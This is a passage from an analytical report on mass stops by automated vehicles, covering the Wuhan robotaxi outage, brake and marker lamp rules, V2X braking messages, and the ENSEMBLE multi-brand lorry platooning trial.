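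Some of the taxis stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road without traffic lights, and other vehicles passed them on both sides. Passengers could open the doors, but the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* reports that some were afraid to get out. According to HK01, one man told reporters that he could not get through on the emergency button and that his taxi drove itself to the shoulder after almost two hours. Police reported no injuries. Later accounts, including NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, describe several rear-end collisions.

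The police gave the cause only as a system failure. A more specific explanation has since appeared, but it has no official confirmation. NOWnews, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, reported a preliminary finding that Baidu engineers had ordered the moving cars to stop where they were in order to collect data. The car news site Carscoops attributes the same explanation to an unnamed source.

凤凰网科技's July 2026 column *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* says instead that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, and that this triggered a fallback that stopped them where they were. The column names no source, but its explanation fits what customer service told passengers that night about a network fault.

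NOWnews expected a final report by the end of May. On 5 September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause, although its taxis had returned to some outlying districts in August. In the meantime, Chinese authorities had suspended new permits for the whole industry, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026).

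The cause of the Wuhan stop matters for the design of a shared signal. If engineers ordered it, their command reached many working cars, apparently with no check on where each would stop. The remedy would then be mainly to control who may send such an order and what it may make a car do.

If the cars stopped because they lost their connection, nobody ordered them to stop, and the weakness was a fallback that might suit one car on a quiet street but not a hundred on main roads. According to 凤凰网科技, a draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June, requires the automated driving system to control the vehicle sensibly with local systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

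### One bad stop and a hundred simultaneous ones

In the Cruise collision, a single car misjudged the scene, and a better decision would have prevented the harm it caused by moving. In San Francisco and Wuhan, better stopping places would also have helped, but much of the trouble came from so many cars stopping for the same reason. A manufacturer can therefore make individual stops safer without reducing the risk of a mass stop.

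An authority that looks only at the failure rate per car cannot tell whether cars are likely to get stuck separately or all together. Suppose a fleet has 100 cars, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being stuck at any given moment. If the cars fail independently, the chance that five or more are stuck at once is below one in ten million. Now suppose the cars fail only when a server they all depend on is down, which is one-thousandth of the time. The average number of stuck cars is still 0.1, but all 100 are stuck whenever the server is down.

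Stops that make sense for each vehicle individually can together block the road. On a three-lane road, a car that stops in the middle lane leaves a lane free on either side. If two more cars stop beside it for the same reason, no lane is left. For each car, stopping in its lane may have been less dangerous than driving on, as long as the others kept moving. The queue behind them then keeps out the ambulances and recovery crews needed to clear the road, unless there is a usable shoulder or the stops are spread out along the road.

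Stopped cars can also overload the remote staff who are supposed to help them. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. At 15 requests a minute, most cars get an answer quickly. At 30 a minute, the queue grows by ten every minute, so after ten minutes 100 cars are waiting and a new request takes five minutes to reach the front. Asking for confirmation at a dark traffic signal is a precaution that causes little delay when one car does it, but when hundreds do it in the same blackout, each request lengthens the wait for the others, and the cars wait in junctions.

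Larger emergencies would probably make the danger from stopped vehicles worse. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that if an operator responds poorly to a blackout, regulators should demand some proof that it can handle an earthquake. San Francisco shares this concern. An earthquake could cut power and communications, start fires and damage roads at the same time, and stranded cars might then block evacuation routes as well as fire engines.

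However, both mass stops involved a single operator's fleet. The cars in each fleet depended on the same company's software, remote staff and servers, so one cause could affect many of them. Neither event is direct evidence of what would happen if cars of several makes received a shared signal. The result might be worse, because other makes and human drivers can still move when one fleet fails today, and a shared signal would stop the other makes too. It might be milder if the makes responded differently and did not all stop in the same places. A signal designed for the purpose could also include instructions for how to stop, which a power cut does not.

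### Could it be safer to keep driving?

One argument for stopping in lane is that driving on with a fault may be worse. A car that cannot see a lorry ahead may hit it at full speed, whereas a stopped car may only cause a delay. The same argument applies to the San Francisco junctions, where a Waymo that crossed without confirmation might have driven into the side of another car. A 40-minute traffic jam is preferable to a fatal collision, at least if nobody in the jam urgently needs an ambulance.

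The 7,000 successful crossings do not refute this. They presumably include many in which the software was confident or a remote employee had confirmed that the way was clear, so they are little evidence of what the waiting cars would have done if they had gone ahead without an answer.

The reply is strongest when the fault affects steering, braking or the detection of nearby traffic. It is much weaker for a car that works properly but has only lost its connection or received an order to stop for data collection. Brettin and colleagues call a system "fail-degraded" if it has a fault but still works at reduced performance while remaining in a safe state. Instead of stopping at once, a car in this condition could drive slowly to the next exit.

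To compare the options, one would multiply the expected harm per minute by the number of minutes for each. Driving on is better if

r_d × t_d < b + r_s × t_s,

where r_d is the expected harm per minute of driving with the fault, t_d is the time needed to reach a safer place, b is the expected harm during braking, r_s is the expected harm per minute of standing in the lane, and t_s is the time until someone removes the car.

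Suppose a faulty car is 2 kilometres from the next exit and can still drive there at 60 km/h, which takes two minutes, while a recovery crew would need 20 minutes to reach the car. Ignoring the risk of the braking itself, driving on is safer unless each minute of it is more than ten times as dangerous as a minute of standing still. If the wait is two hours, as it nearly was for some passengers in Wuhan, the factor is 60. In a mass stop, both the danger per minute of standing still and the length of the wait rise with the number of cars involved, because the road is more obstructed and the crews have more cars to collect.

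Nobody outside the companies can currently fill in these figures. Estimating the danger of stopping would require a record of every stop with its location, duration, cause and traffic conditions, along with any collisions, near-collisions and delays to emergency vehicles. Estimating the danger of driving on would require the distance that vehicles covered with each type of fault and what happened on the way. Crash records alone would not be enough, because they leave out the stops and kilometres in which nothing went wrong.

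Even complete records could make stopping look more dangerous than it is if vehicles with serious faults stop and those with minor faults drive on. Comparing how different makes respond to the same fault could help avoid this bias. ISO leaves manufacturers to decide which faults should trigger an MRM, so one make of car might stop for a fault that another would carry to the next exit. The comparison would require manufacturers to use the same fault categories, which the industry has not agreed on.

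San Francisco's figures on stopped automated vehicles are incomplete. SFMTA has asked for companies to disclose the number, duration and location of stoppages to local authorities on request, but Waymo treats the detailed reports it files with the state as confidential. According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives declined at the March hearing to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

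## Which stop signals do vehicles of all makes already share?

Vehicles of different makes already share several signals, all of them stop notices. For example, car B can see car A's brake lamps and, with the right radio, can receive a message that A is braking hard. The designers of these signals mostly had in mind human drivers who brake suddenly or whose vehicles break down. An automated driving system (ADS) performing a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) often brakes moderately and on purpose, so some of these signals stay off as it stops.

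### Brake lamps and hazard lamps

Brake lamps are the only stop signal that almost every road vehicle can give. A draft of the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 102/00* (2025) describes their purpose as showing those behind that "the driver is applying the service brake". In an automated car no driver does this, so the UN braking regulations require the lamps to light when the vehicle's electronics trigger the braking, although manufacturers may leave them off when deceleration is below 0.7 m/s². A car slowing from 100 km/h at 0.6 m/s² would take 46 seconds and some 640 metres to stop, possibly without showing a brake lamp. An MRM is unlikely to be that gentle throughout, but it might be in its first few seconds.

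UN Regulation No. 48 governs which lamps a vehicle carries and when they light. It was also written for vehicles with a driver, and an August 2025 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would amend it to cover vehicles that an ADS drives. According to GlobalAutoRegs, France's representative told WP.29, the UN vehicle forum, in March 2026 of 93 proposals to amend existing regulations for automated driving.

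A steady brake lamp looks the same whether the car is slowing for a bend or coming to a complete stop. Hazard lamps give a little more information. The United Nations (1982) defines the hazard warning as all the direction indicators working together to show that the vehicle is temporarily a special danger. The lamps blink once or twice a second, and a car may show them while moving slowly in a queue as well as when it is parked. The turn signal uses the same lamps, so a car trying to reach the shoulder has to interrupt its hazard warning to signal a lane change.

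In the United States, a lorry driver who stops on a motorway must put out warning triangles or similar devices, which a driverless lorry cannot do. The federal agency for motor carriers has begun to allow driverless lorries to use warning beacons on the cab when they stop on a shoulder, according to Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*. The lorry company Aurora tried the beacons on 34 vehicles over three months and reported no crashes while they were lit, according to PolicyRisk's *Self-Driving Trucks Get Flashing Light Pass from Feds*. The lorries covered more than 500,000 miles in that time, but the beacons were on for less than ten hours in total, so the lack of crashes is weak evidence about a danger that might cause one crash in thousands of hours.

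### The flashing emergency stop signal

No. 48 also provides for an emergency stop signal, in which all the brake lamps or all the direction indicators flash quickly to show that the vehicle is braking unusually hard. They flash four times a second, plus or minus one. According to CameraMatics' *Vehicle Emergency Stop Signal*, a supplier's summary of the UN wording, lamps with filaments may not flash more than four times a second, and the signal works only above 50 km/h. It switches on and off automatically.

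The braking system triggers the flashing signal. In a car, the manufacturer may set the threshold at any deceleration of 6 m/s² or more, and the flashing must end by the time deceleration falls below 2.5 m/s². For buses and heavy lorries, the threshold must be at least 4 m/s². Manufacturers may also have the signal start when the anti-lock brakes are fully active.

The emergency-stop signal was once optional, but a change to UN Regulation No. 48, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R48* (2019), made it compulsory, in line with EU law. Vehicles in the United States follow a national standard that requires brake lamps to burn steadily, so the same model may flash its brake lamps in Germany but not in California.

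In an MRM under UN Regulation No. 157, car A must show its brake lamps while it brakes and its hazard lamps throughout. The emergency stop signal will probably stay off, because the target deceleration is at most 4 m/s² and the signal may only start at 6 m/s². Even if a severe failure makes A brake harder, Regulation No. 48 requires the signal to be off whenever the hazard lamps are on. After ordinary hard braking, No. 48 allows the hazard lamps to come on automatically once the emergency stop signal has ended, and it also allows this after a collision, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

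For other automated vehicles, the proposed guidance for UN Regulation No. 185 includes hazard lights only as a possibility, though national traffic rules may require them. A driver behind such a vehicle can count on the brake lamps but not on any other light signal.

### A lamp for automated driving

None of these lamps shows whether a human or an ADS is driving, which is the purpose of the blue-green marker lamps. Alexander Mankowsky, a former futurist at Mercedes, argues in auto motor und sport's *China verbietet Mercedes-Idee* that a simple coloured light at the front and rear would be enough for people to adapt to the car's behaviour. Without the light, they could not tell whether an ADS was minimising risk or a human driver was slow or distracted.

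WP.29 has not adopted a rule for the lamps. In October 2025, Japan urged its lighting group to have one ready by mid-2026, when the new regulation on automated driving was due, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *TF AVSR* (2025). The group did not see a first draft until October 2026, when the European Commission and the Netherlands expressed reservations about the turquoise colour. The chair asked for an official document for the next session, GlobalAutoRegs reports. No. 185 could therefore enter into force before there is a UN standard for the lamps.

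The drafts also differ on whether manufacturers must fit the lamp. GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a June draft from an international group of lighting experts, made front and rear lamps compulsory, with a rear brightness of 20 to 120 candela by day and 4 to 42 at night. By September, GTB had changed this to requirements for lamps "if fitted" and tentatively stated that countries could still prohibit their use. In both versions, the lamps light automatically when the ADS is driving.

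NHTSA's October proposal likewise makes the lamp optional, and the agency wrote that it could not quantify the safety benefit. Tamindir's *Otonom Sürüşteki Otomobiller Camgöbeği Işık Yakabilecek* (2026) describes four to eight lamps that light only while nobody inside is expected to watch the road. Land Line reported a public comment warning that drivers might exploit a car they know to be cautious by cutting in front of it or braking sharply to make it yield.

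China's experience shows why makers need to agree on what such a lamp means. Manufacturers there had fitted blue or turquoise lamps without approval and lit them under different conditions, and according to auto motor und sport the authorities banned the lamps on newly registered cars from 27 July 2026. IT之家's *官方定调 L2 级别智驾禁用“小蓝灯”，多家车企已于 7 月陆续收到相关消息* reports that a draft standard published that October would allow a blue-green lamp only on cars with a Level 3 system or higher. Mercedes has permission to test turquoise lamps in Germany until July 2028, according to Mondo's *Stižu nova tirkizna svjetla na automobilima*.

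Other drivers can't tell from a marker lamp alone that an automated vehicle is making an emergency stop. Under a September proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026), the lamp would burn steadily and change brightness only between day and night, so it would look the same during an MRM as in normal driving. If an ADS failed so badly that a simpler function had to stop the car, the lamp might go out, which is also what the driver behind would see when a human takes over successfully. NHTSA has asked for comments on whether the lamp should flash to show pedestrians what the car is about to do. A flash pattern for MRMs would be a similar idea, but no draft so far includes one.

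### Braking messages by radio

A driver behind a lorry or approaching a bend may not see the lamps of a vehicle ahead. Direct radio messages between vehicles, known as V2X, can still reach that driver. North America and Europe have taken different approaches to these messages.

A vehicle using the North American basic safety message, defined in SAE International's standard J2735, regularly reports its motion and adds a flag if it is braking hard. In Europe, vehicles also send regular reports, called cooperative awareness messages, but they announce hazards in a separate message, the Decentralized Environmental Notification Message (DENM) of the standards body ETSI, which they send only when something has happened.

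| | Basic safety message with hard-braking flag | DENM for emergency braking | DENM for a stationary vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Deceleration above 0.4 g, or about 3.9 m/s² | The car's own emergency braking signal, or alternatively more than 7 m/s² for half a second at over 20 km/h | A stopped or broken-down vehicle, or one that has crashed |
| Main fields | Position, speed, heading, acceleration, state of the brakes, vehicle size, event flags | Place and time of the event, cause code, reliability of the information, speed, recent path | As for emergency braking, with optional details such as the lane and the time since the vehicle stopped |
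| Rate | Normally ten a second, fewer on a crowded channel | One message per event, with short-term repeats | Repeats and updates while the vehicle stands |
| Usual direct range | About 300 metres | A few hundred metres, more with a clear view | A few hundred metres; other stations can pass it on |
| Must the receiver stop? | No | No | No |

According to the Slovenian standards body SIST (2019), a DENM has a header and four "containers", which hold data for managing the message, a description of the situation, the location, and optional extras. The situation container includes a numerical cause code, so a car of any make can read the reason for the warning even if it and the sender use different languages or maps. The receiver's software then turns the code into a symbol or a spoken warning.

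The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, an association of manufacturers and suppliers, specifies when cars should send the messages. Its specification for dangerous situations covers three cases: the electronic emergency brake light, automatic braking, and activation of reversible restraints, such as seat belts that tighten before a crash. It treats stationary vehicles separately. In July 2022 it removed the hazard lights from one trigger condition for the stationary vehicle warning, according to *Triggering Conditions and Data Quality Stationary Vehicle Warning* (2022). The role of hazard lights matters for an automated car because it might stop with no one on board to switch them on.

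In an ordinary MRM, car A may trigger different notices on the two continents. Braking at 4 m/s² is just enough to set the North American flag, but braking at 3.5 m/s² is not. Neither would trigger the European emergency-braking message, and a DENM for a stationary vehicle would be sent only after A had stopped. A needs seven seconds to stop from 100 km/h at 4 m/s², and during that time European receivers would have to detect its falling speed from its regular reports. The reports contain enough information for that, but the receiver has to infer that A is going to stop in the lane.

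Neither of the established code lists has an entry for an MRM. The event flags in the 2016 edition of J2735 include hard braking, hazard lamps, anti-lock braking, a flat tyre and a disabled vehicle. The European Commission (2019) based its profiles for these services on the 2018 edition of ETSI's dictionary, whose codes distinguish a stationary vehicle after a crash from one with a breakdown or a medical emergency on board. The dictionary has breakdown codes for an empty tank and for problems with the engine, brakes, steering and tyres, but none for a failed radar or for driving in heavy rain that the ADS was not designed for.

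Adding a code would be a small technical change. ETSI's dictionary uses only seven of the 256 values for roadworks, including one for "unavailable", and reserves the rest. A new value under "dangerous situation" could mean that an ADS is performing an MRM, and older receivers that did not recognise it should still be able to read the general category. The ADS could send the message when it decides to stop, before braking starts. Under No. 157, it could even send the message during the ten-second warning to the driver, while the car was still at full speed. That would produce some false alarms, since most drivers presumably take over when asked.

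### What the receiver does with a warning

A vehicle that receives one of these messages usually just shows its driver a warning. *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* (Häfner, Ott and Schmitt, 2023), written by two BMW employees and one from the Technical University of Munich, states that no automated driving manoeuvre relies solely on a received basic safety message or the warning it triggers. The vehicle at least checks the message against its other sensors, for instance to confirm that there is a traffic jam ahead.

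An SAE scheme, J3216, sorts cooperation between vehicles into four classes. In the first, vehicles share their status; in the second, they share what they intend to do; in the third, they seek agreement; and in the fourth, one party prescribes what another does. The braking messages belong to the first class. A code announcing an MRM would add some intent, which belongs to the second. A stop command would belong to the fourth, so it would need much more than another entry in the code list.

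Other message types exist for vehicles that plan manoeuvres together or follow one another in platoons, but those vehicles have agreed to cooperate, at least for a few seconds. A braking notice needs no such agreement, which makes it easy to share between companies but also means the sender cannot know whether anybody has received it or acted on it.

If a car must confirm a message with its own sensors before acting, the message can lose its benefit in the situation it was designed for. When a lorry hides car A from a car farther back, the rear car's camera cannot confirm that A is braking. The rear car could wait for the lorry's brake lamps to come on, but then the message has given it no earlier warning. A compromise is to respond in proportion to the evidence. The rear car could release the accelerator and prepare its brakes when the message arrives, then brake once its own sensors confirm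 the danger.

### Five cars at 100 km/h

A line of five cars travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres a second, illustrates the possible gain. Suppose that each car can detect only the car directly ahead and takes 0.5 seconds to react when it brakes. When the first car brakes, the second reacts after 0.5 seconds, the third after 1.0, the fourth after 1.5 and the fifth after 2.0. If the first car also broadcast a notice, and all the others received it and reacted after 0.1 seconds, the fifth car would start braking 1.9 seconds, or about 53 metres, earlier. The second car would start 0.4 seconds, or about 11 metres, earlier.

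Both assumed delays are on the short side. In a 2000 review of driver reaction times, the psychologist Marc Green estimated that drivers take about 1.25 seconds to respond to an unexpected brake lamp. If each driver took that long, the fifth car would react only after 5 seconds. For adaptive cruise control, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published road measurements in 2019 that gave response times of roughly 0.8 to 1.2 seconds.

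That driver would still have to react after hearing a broadcast warning at 0.1 seconds. If reacting also took 1.25 seconds, the driver would brake after 1.35 seconds and gain 3.65 seconds, or about 101 metres. The broadcast therefore gains more time for slow human drivers than for quick automated ones.

The assumed 0.1 seconds is reasonable for the radio transmission alone. A car that sends ten messages a second may wait up to 0.1 seconds to send the next one, which then usually arrives within a few hundredths of a second. But the car's braking must cross a threshold before it sends a warning. The alternative European trigger requires half a second of very hard braking, which would raise the total from 0.1 to at least 0.6 seconds and cut the fifth car's gain to 1.4 seconds, or 39 metres. An ADS could avoid this extra delay by sending its notice when it decides to stop.

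The broadcast also adds less than 53 metres of safety margin, because if all five cars brake equally hard and each reacts 0.5 seconds after the one ahead, a gap of 14 metres between neighbours is enough to prevent a collision even without radio. The broadcast helps most when something in the chain goes wrong, for example when the driver of the third car is looking at a phone and takes 2.5 seconds to react. The fifth car would then start braking after 4 seconds instead of 2 without a broadcast, but with one it can start slowing before the third car does, which also protects whoever is behind it.

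### Why most pairs of cars cannot talk

The example assumes that all five cars have compatible radios. If a share p of vehicles has such radios, distributed at random, the chance that two vehicles that meet can communicate is p². That chance is 1% when p is 10%, 9% when p is 30%, and still only 25% when half of all vehicles are equipped.

A broadcast does somewhat better than a single pair, because it needs to reach only one of the cars behind to be of some use. At p = 30%, the chance that the first of the five cars can send and at least one of the other four can receive is

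0.3 × (1 − 0.7⁴) ≈ 23%.

If regulators required a transmitter on every vehicle with an ADS, the first factor would be 1 whenever an automated vehicle stopped. The chance that at least one of the four cars behind received its notice would rise to 76%, although each car's chance would still be only 30%. This rule would thus remove much of the problem on the sending side without waiting for the rest of the fleet to be equipped.

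Equipped vehicles also need the same type of radio to exchange braking warnings. One type, called ITS-G5 in Europe, is a form of Wi-Fi adapted for vehicles. The other, cellular V2X, derives from mobile phone technology but can also send signals directly between cars without a network. Both can carry a braking warning, and the industry association 5GAA (2021) lists emergency brake warning among the uses of cellular V2X, but neither type can decode the other's signals. If 30% of vehicles had radios, split equally between the two types, only 4.5% of random vehicle pairs could communicate. The newer 5G version of cellular V2X is not directly compatible with the older 4G version either, so a car needs both to communicate with all cellular V2X vehicles.

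Governments have dealt with this differently in the spectrum around 5.9 GHz.

- The European Union has harmonised 5,875 to 5,935 MHz for transport, with the top of the band going to urban rail. Its 2020 decision does not choose between the two families.
- The United States has kept 5,895 to 5,925 MHz for vehicles and given the rest of the former band to Wi-Fi. In November 2024 the communications regulator made cellular V2X the only permitted technology there, and gave users of the older radios about two years to leave.
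- China assigned 5,905 to 5,925 MHz to cellular V2X in 2018.

The split is therefore mainly a European problem. Häfner and colleagues thought it unrealistic that both families would persist in one region, but suggested that roadside equipment could relay messages between vehicles that cannot communicate directly. A roadside unit with both radios could repeat car A's notice in the other format. That would work near a tunnel or a busy junction, where an authority has reason to install one, but probably not on an ordinary stretch of road.

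Even after a radio technology is chosen, carmakers may not install it. NHTSA proposed in 2017 that all new cars should carry V2X radios, but withdrew the proposal in 2023. The European Commission's 2019 rules would have set common requirements for V2X services without making the equipment compulsory, but the member states rejected them. According to Häfner and colleagues, V2X warnings to drivers were spreading faster in China by 2023 because V2X was an essential part of the government's strategy for connected vehicles.

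Reliable counts of equipped cars for 2025 and 2026 are scarce. Volkswagen began fitting ITS-G5 to the Golf in 2019 and later to its electric models, which makes it the main source of equipped cars in Europe. If two million of the EU's roughly 250 million cars had the radio, which is a guess at the scale, the equipped share p would be 0.8% and about one in 16,000 random pairs of cars could communicate. Someone who buys an equipped car today pays for a radio that mostly benefits later buyers.

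Manufacturers have partly got round this by using the mobile connection that most new cars have. Several exchange reports of hazards, such as broken-down vehicles and slippery roads, through their servers under a European arrangement called Data for Road Safety. The reports can reach cars that have no V2X radio, and the companies need to share only the hazard and its location. But each message passes through at least two companies' computers, and Häfner and colleagues doubt that a chain of several servers is fast enough even for manoeuvres that can take up to a second to negotiate. A warning about a stationary car is still useful to a driver five kilometres away if it arrives a few seconds late, but it would reach the fifth car in the line after the crash.

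## What have trials of shared stopping protocols shown?

Most V2X warnings today only alert a driver. In the European project ENSEMBLE, lorries from competing manufacturers braked automatically in response to each other's messages. In some car parks and mines, a single operator can stop driverless machines. These trials show that a shared protocol can work between manufacturers, but all of them had help that ordinary roads don't provide.

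### Seven lorries near Barcelona

The ENSEMBLE project worked on platooning, in which lorries follow one another in a line and coordinate their speed by radio. It ran from June 2018 to March 2022 with 20 million euros of EU funding, according to *Overview of the project* by Hoedemaeker, who coordinated it at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. Truck Locator's *IVECO Takes Further Step Towards Connected & Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports that seven lorries drove as one platoon in real traffic near Barcelona on 23 September 2021.

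TNO's *Safer European roads thanks to breakthrough in truck platooning* (2021) refers to seven manufacturers. Hoedemaeker's list of partners has seven brands but only six companies, since Volvo Group makes both Volvo and Renault lorries. Two of those companies, MAN and Scania, share a parent company, Traton. The platoon therefore combined lorries from five independent groups, which is still a fair test of whether competitors can agree on a protocol.

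The partners held nine test sessions from March 2020, but only two to four companies took part in each of the first eight. The pandemic forced them to cancel an earlier meeting of all seven brands, so they first brought all the lorries together in September 2021, less than three weeks before the drive.

### What the makers agreed on and what they kept

The partners wrote their specification for a "white-label truck", an imaginary lorry with only the features that all the makes share. *Final Version Functional specification for white-label truck* (Mascalchi, Willemsen and colleagues, 2022) divides platooning into four layers. The top two match lorries and plan their routes. Below them, the tactical layer handles joining, leaving and the exchange of information. The operational layer controls each lorry's accelerator and brakes.

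The tactical layer and the radio messages had to be the same in every make. For the operational layer, the partners agreed only on what a lorry must be able to do, such as measure the distance to the lorry ahead. Each maker decided which sensors to use, where to put them and how to program the controller. The buttons and symbols in the cab could differ if they followed the same basic logic.

The lorries sent one another their position, length, heading, speed and acceleration, along with details such as the curvature of the road and the distance to the lane markings. They did not exchange camera images or control software. This is encouraging for manufacturers that want to keep their data private, because a good sensor on the lorry behind could measure most of the shared information anyway.

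The makers did share some software for testing. *Operational (non-automotive grade) ITS-G5 communication, supporting the multi-brand truck* (de Jongh and van de Sluis, 2019) describes a tool that imitates another vehicle, so that a manufacturer could test its own version of the protocol before meeting a competitor's lorry. The partners also built a reference version and compared each make's radio messages with it. Daimler Truck put this reference version directly into its own system, according to *EU ENSEMBLE Project* (Schmeitz, Willemsen and Ellwanger, 2023). Because at least one maker did not build the common part independently, the successful drive is weaker evidence that a written standard alone is enough.

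### How one lorry's braking reached the next

Lorries in ENSEMBLE continually broadcast their actual and intended acceleration, and had no message that meant "stop". The intended acceleration was what the driver's pedal or the cruise control had just requested, so it changed before the lorry began to slow. A following lorry recognised emergency braking when the broadcast deceleration exceeded 4 m/s².

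The intended acceleration gives the earliest warning, but it might be wrong. The follower can check it against its own radar and the actual acceleration, which arrives later. The signal is still a stop notice, but it has a more direct effect than the notices cars send today because the follower's controller may start braking before its driver reacts.

The partners limited a lorry's automatic braking in response to a message to 3.5 m/s² until the system had completed a collision warning. Manufacturers could allow harder braking after that, but only if at least one other sensor confirmed the danger. A false message could therefore cause moderate braking but not, by itself, an emergency stop. The driver could also override unnecessary braking.

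The lorries sent these control messages every 50 milliseconds. At 80 km/h, a lorry covers 1.1 metres between messages. The normal gap between lorries was 1.4 to 1.6 seconds, or about 31 to 36 metres at that speed.

The partners had originally planned a gap of 0.8 seconds, about 18 metres, with the driver ready to step in if something failed. A safety analysis in 2019 found that this would not work because drivers would get used to the system controlling their speed, and their average reaction time after a failure might rise to more than two seconds. The analysis put the hazard in the most demanding class of ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics. Meeting the requirements of that class would have taken too long, so the partners widened the gap and treated the system as a driver aid, with the driver still responsible.

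Even with the wider gap, automatic braking was not always enough. In a simulation by Mascalchi and colleagues, a lorry at 90 km/h that could brake at only 3.5 m/s² needed a gap of 2.3 seconds to avoid hitting the lorry ahead when that one braked at 8 m/s². In a real emergency like this, the platoon would have depended on the warned driver or a separate emergency braking system.

Measurements would be better evidence than a simulation. CORDIS, the EU's research portal, lists separate reports on the track and open-road tests in *ENabling SafE Multi-Brand pLatooning for Europe*. The project's final summary on CORDIS, *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, confirms that both kinds of test took place but gives no stopping distances. The public drive showed that the seven makes could hold a platoon together in traffic, which is much easier than stopping from full speed without a collision.

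### When the messages stop arriving

A lorry that received no control message from its neighbour for 150 milliseconds treated the connection as lost. It then began a "split", ending the link with that neighbour and continuing under ordinary adaptive cruise control rather than stopping. If the break was in the middle of a platoon, the two halves continued as separate platoons.

This worked because each lorry could manage without the link. It was already driving at a normal cruise-control distance, its radar still measured the gap and it had a driver. The partners therefore saw no need for a lorry to take any specific action before disconnecting, though a maker could add its own conditions.

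A short timeout also makes false alarms likely. If 10% of messages are lost, independently of one another, three in a row will go missing about once a minute on each link. If 1% are lost, this will happen about once every 14 hours. These figures are only a rough guide, because real losses tend to come in clusters, for instance when a vehicle blocks the signal. A platoon that stopped every time three messages in a row went missing would endanger the traffic behind it.

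The tests also showed that a lorry could miss two messages in a row without triggering the timeout, and anything sent only in those messages was lost without warning. This could happen to a request to split the platoon, which the sender might include only once. Mascalchi and colleagues suggest repeating such information over several messages. If 10% of messages are lost at random, sending a request three times instead of once cuts the chance of losing it from one in ten to one in a thousand. Sending all three messages takes a tenth of a second longer than sending one.

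The partners also limited how a lorry could increase its distance from the one ahead. It could decelerate at no more than 0.5 m/s² and drive at most 10 km/h slower than the leader. Without the second limit, if seven lorries all opened their gaps at once by driving 5 km/h slower than the one ahead, the last would be driving 30 km/h slower than the first. Vehicles behind the platoon would suddenly meet a slow obstacle.

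The ENSEMBLE partners also designed a second kind of platoon but did not build it. It would have a driver in the first lorry and up to two driverless lorries behind, with gaps as short as 0.3 seconds. The followers would depend on the lorry ahead for their route, so one that lost its leader could not continue to its destination. According to Hoedemaeker's overview, such lorries are expected to stop themselves safely if necessary.

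Whether a vehicle should stop when it loses its connection depends on what it can still do without one. If the taxis in Wuhan stopped because they had lost contact with the cloud, they could probably still detect the road and steer.

### What the joint tests uncovered

The most instructive fault arose because manufacturers interpreted an ambiguous specification differently. When a lorry joined, the platoon received a new encryption key, and each lorry had to update its record of how many lorries there were and its own position in the line. Some makes of lorry updated the record as soon as they received the message with the new key, while others waited until they had switched to that key.

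The partners agreed on a temporary fix for the demonstration and left a permanent one to the standards bodies. The mistake did not affect how the platoon drove. But these companies had written the protocol together and tested it in smaller groups for 18 months, and they discovered the difference only when all of them met. Manufacturers that knew a stop signal only from a published standard would probably find more such differences, including some on the road.

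Another problem arose because some lorries sent every message twice for reliability, which could cause a failure in another maker's lorry. When a lorry received the second copy of a request to join, it could create a second encryption key and never pass it on. It might then encrypt its messages with this key, which the new member did not have. A simple fix is for the receiver to recognise and discard repeated messages.

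The radio equipment was also close to its limits. In a stress test, a platoon of eight lorries using equipment from two makers had trouble sustaining 20 messages a second per lorry. At that rate, each lorry may have to process 140 messages a second from the other seven. Checking the digital signature on every message took a lot of computing power, so Mascalchi and colleagues propose checking signatures less often or relying on encryption alone within the platoon. They doubt that the tested solution could handle many more vehicles on the hardware of the time. A busy motorway has far more than eight vehicles within radio range, though most would not need to send control messages at this rate.

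### A working protocol without a market

ENSEMBLE's protocol worked well enough for a demonstration, but the version the partners built did not save fuel. The lorries drove 1.5 seconds apart, hardly closer than lorries already drive, so they gained little from one another's slipstream. CORDIS reports that only the version with driverless followers offered haulage companies a direct business case, mainly because it would cut driver costs. That version did not fit European law, and some of its technology was not ready.

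*Truck platooning projects, programs and cooperation groups* (Schmeitz, 2022) describes a single-make trial in Germany in which two linked MAN lorries covered some 35,000 kilometres between Munich and Nuremberg over seven months, only 15 to 21 metres apart. They used 3 to 4% less fuel, and the driver of the second lorry had to intervene about once every 2,000 kilometres.

The industry apparently did not find these savings large enough. Daimler had already said in January 2019 that it saw no business case for platooning in American long-distance haulage. Multi-brand platooning does not appear to have become a regular product since ENSEMBLE ended, but Hoedemaeker reports that the project contributed to an ISO standard on platooning and to preparatory work at ETSI.

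CORDIS expects the tested version to bring benefits such as safer traffic and more room on the road, but these go largely to people other than the buyer. A common stop signal would have the same problem, and unless regulators require it, a technically sound protocol could be published as a standard but never adopted.

### Choosing a better place to stop

TransAID, a European research project led by the German Aerospace Center (DLR), approached the problem from the perspective of roadside infrastructure. It considered places where many automated cars might have to hand control to their drivers at once, such as just before roadworks that their systems could not handle. If several drivers failed to respond, their cars might all stop on the same short stretch of road and block it.

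In TransAID's design, roadside equipment gives each car its own place or time for the handover to its driver, to spread the handovers out along the road. If a driver still does not respond, the equipment can send the car the location of a free space ahead where it can stop outside the traffic lane. The car itself triggers the minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM), and the equipment only helps it choose where to stop, so the message is not a stop command.

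Spreading out the handovers would not by itself reduce the number that fail. If 20 cars each have a 5% chance of a failed handover, an average of one car will have to stop, wherever the requests take place. There is a 26% chance that at least two will have to stop. A single safe space would then be too small, and the equipment would have to keep track of which spaces were taken.

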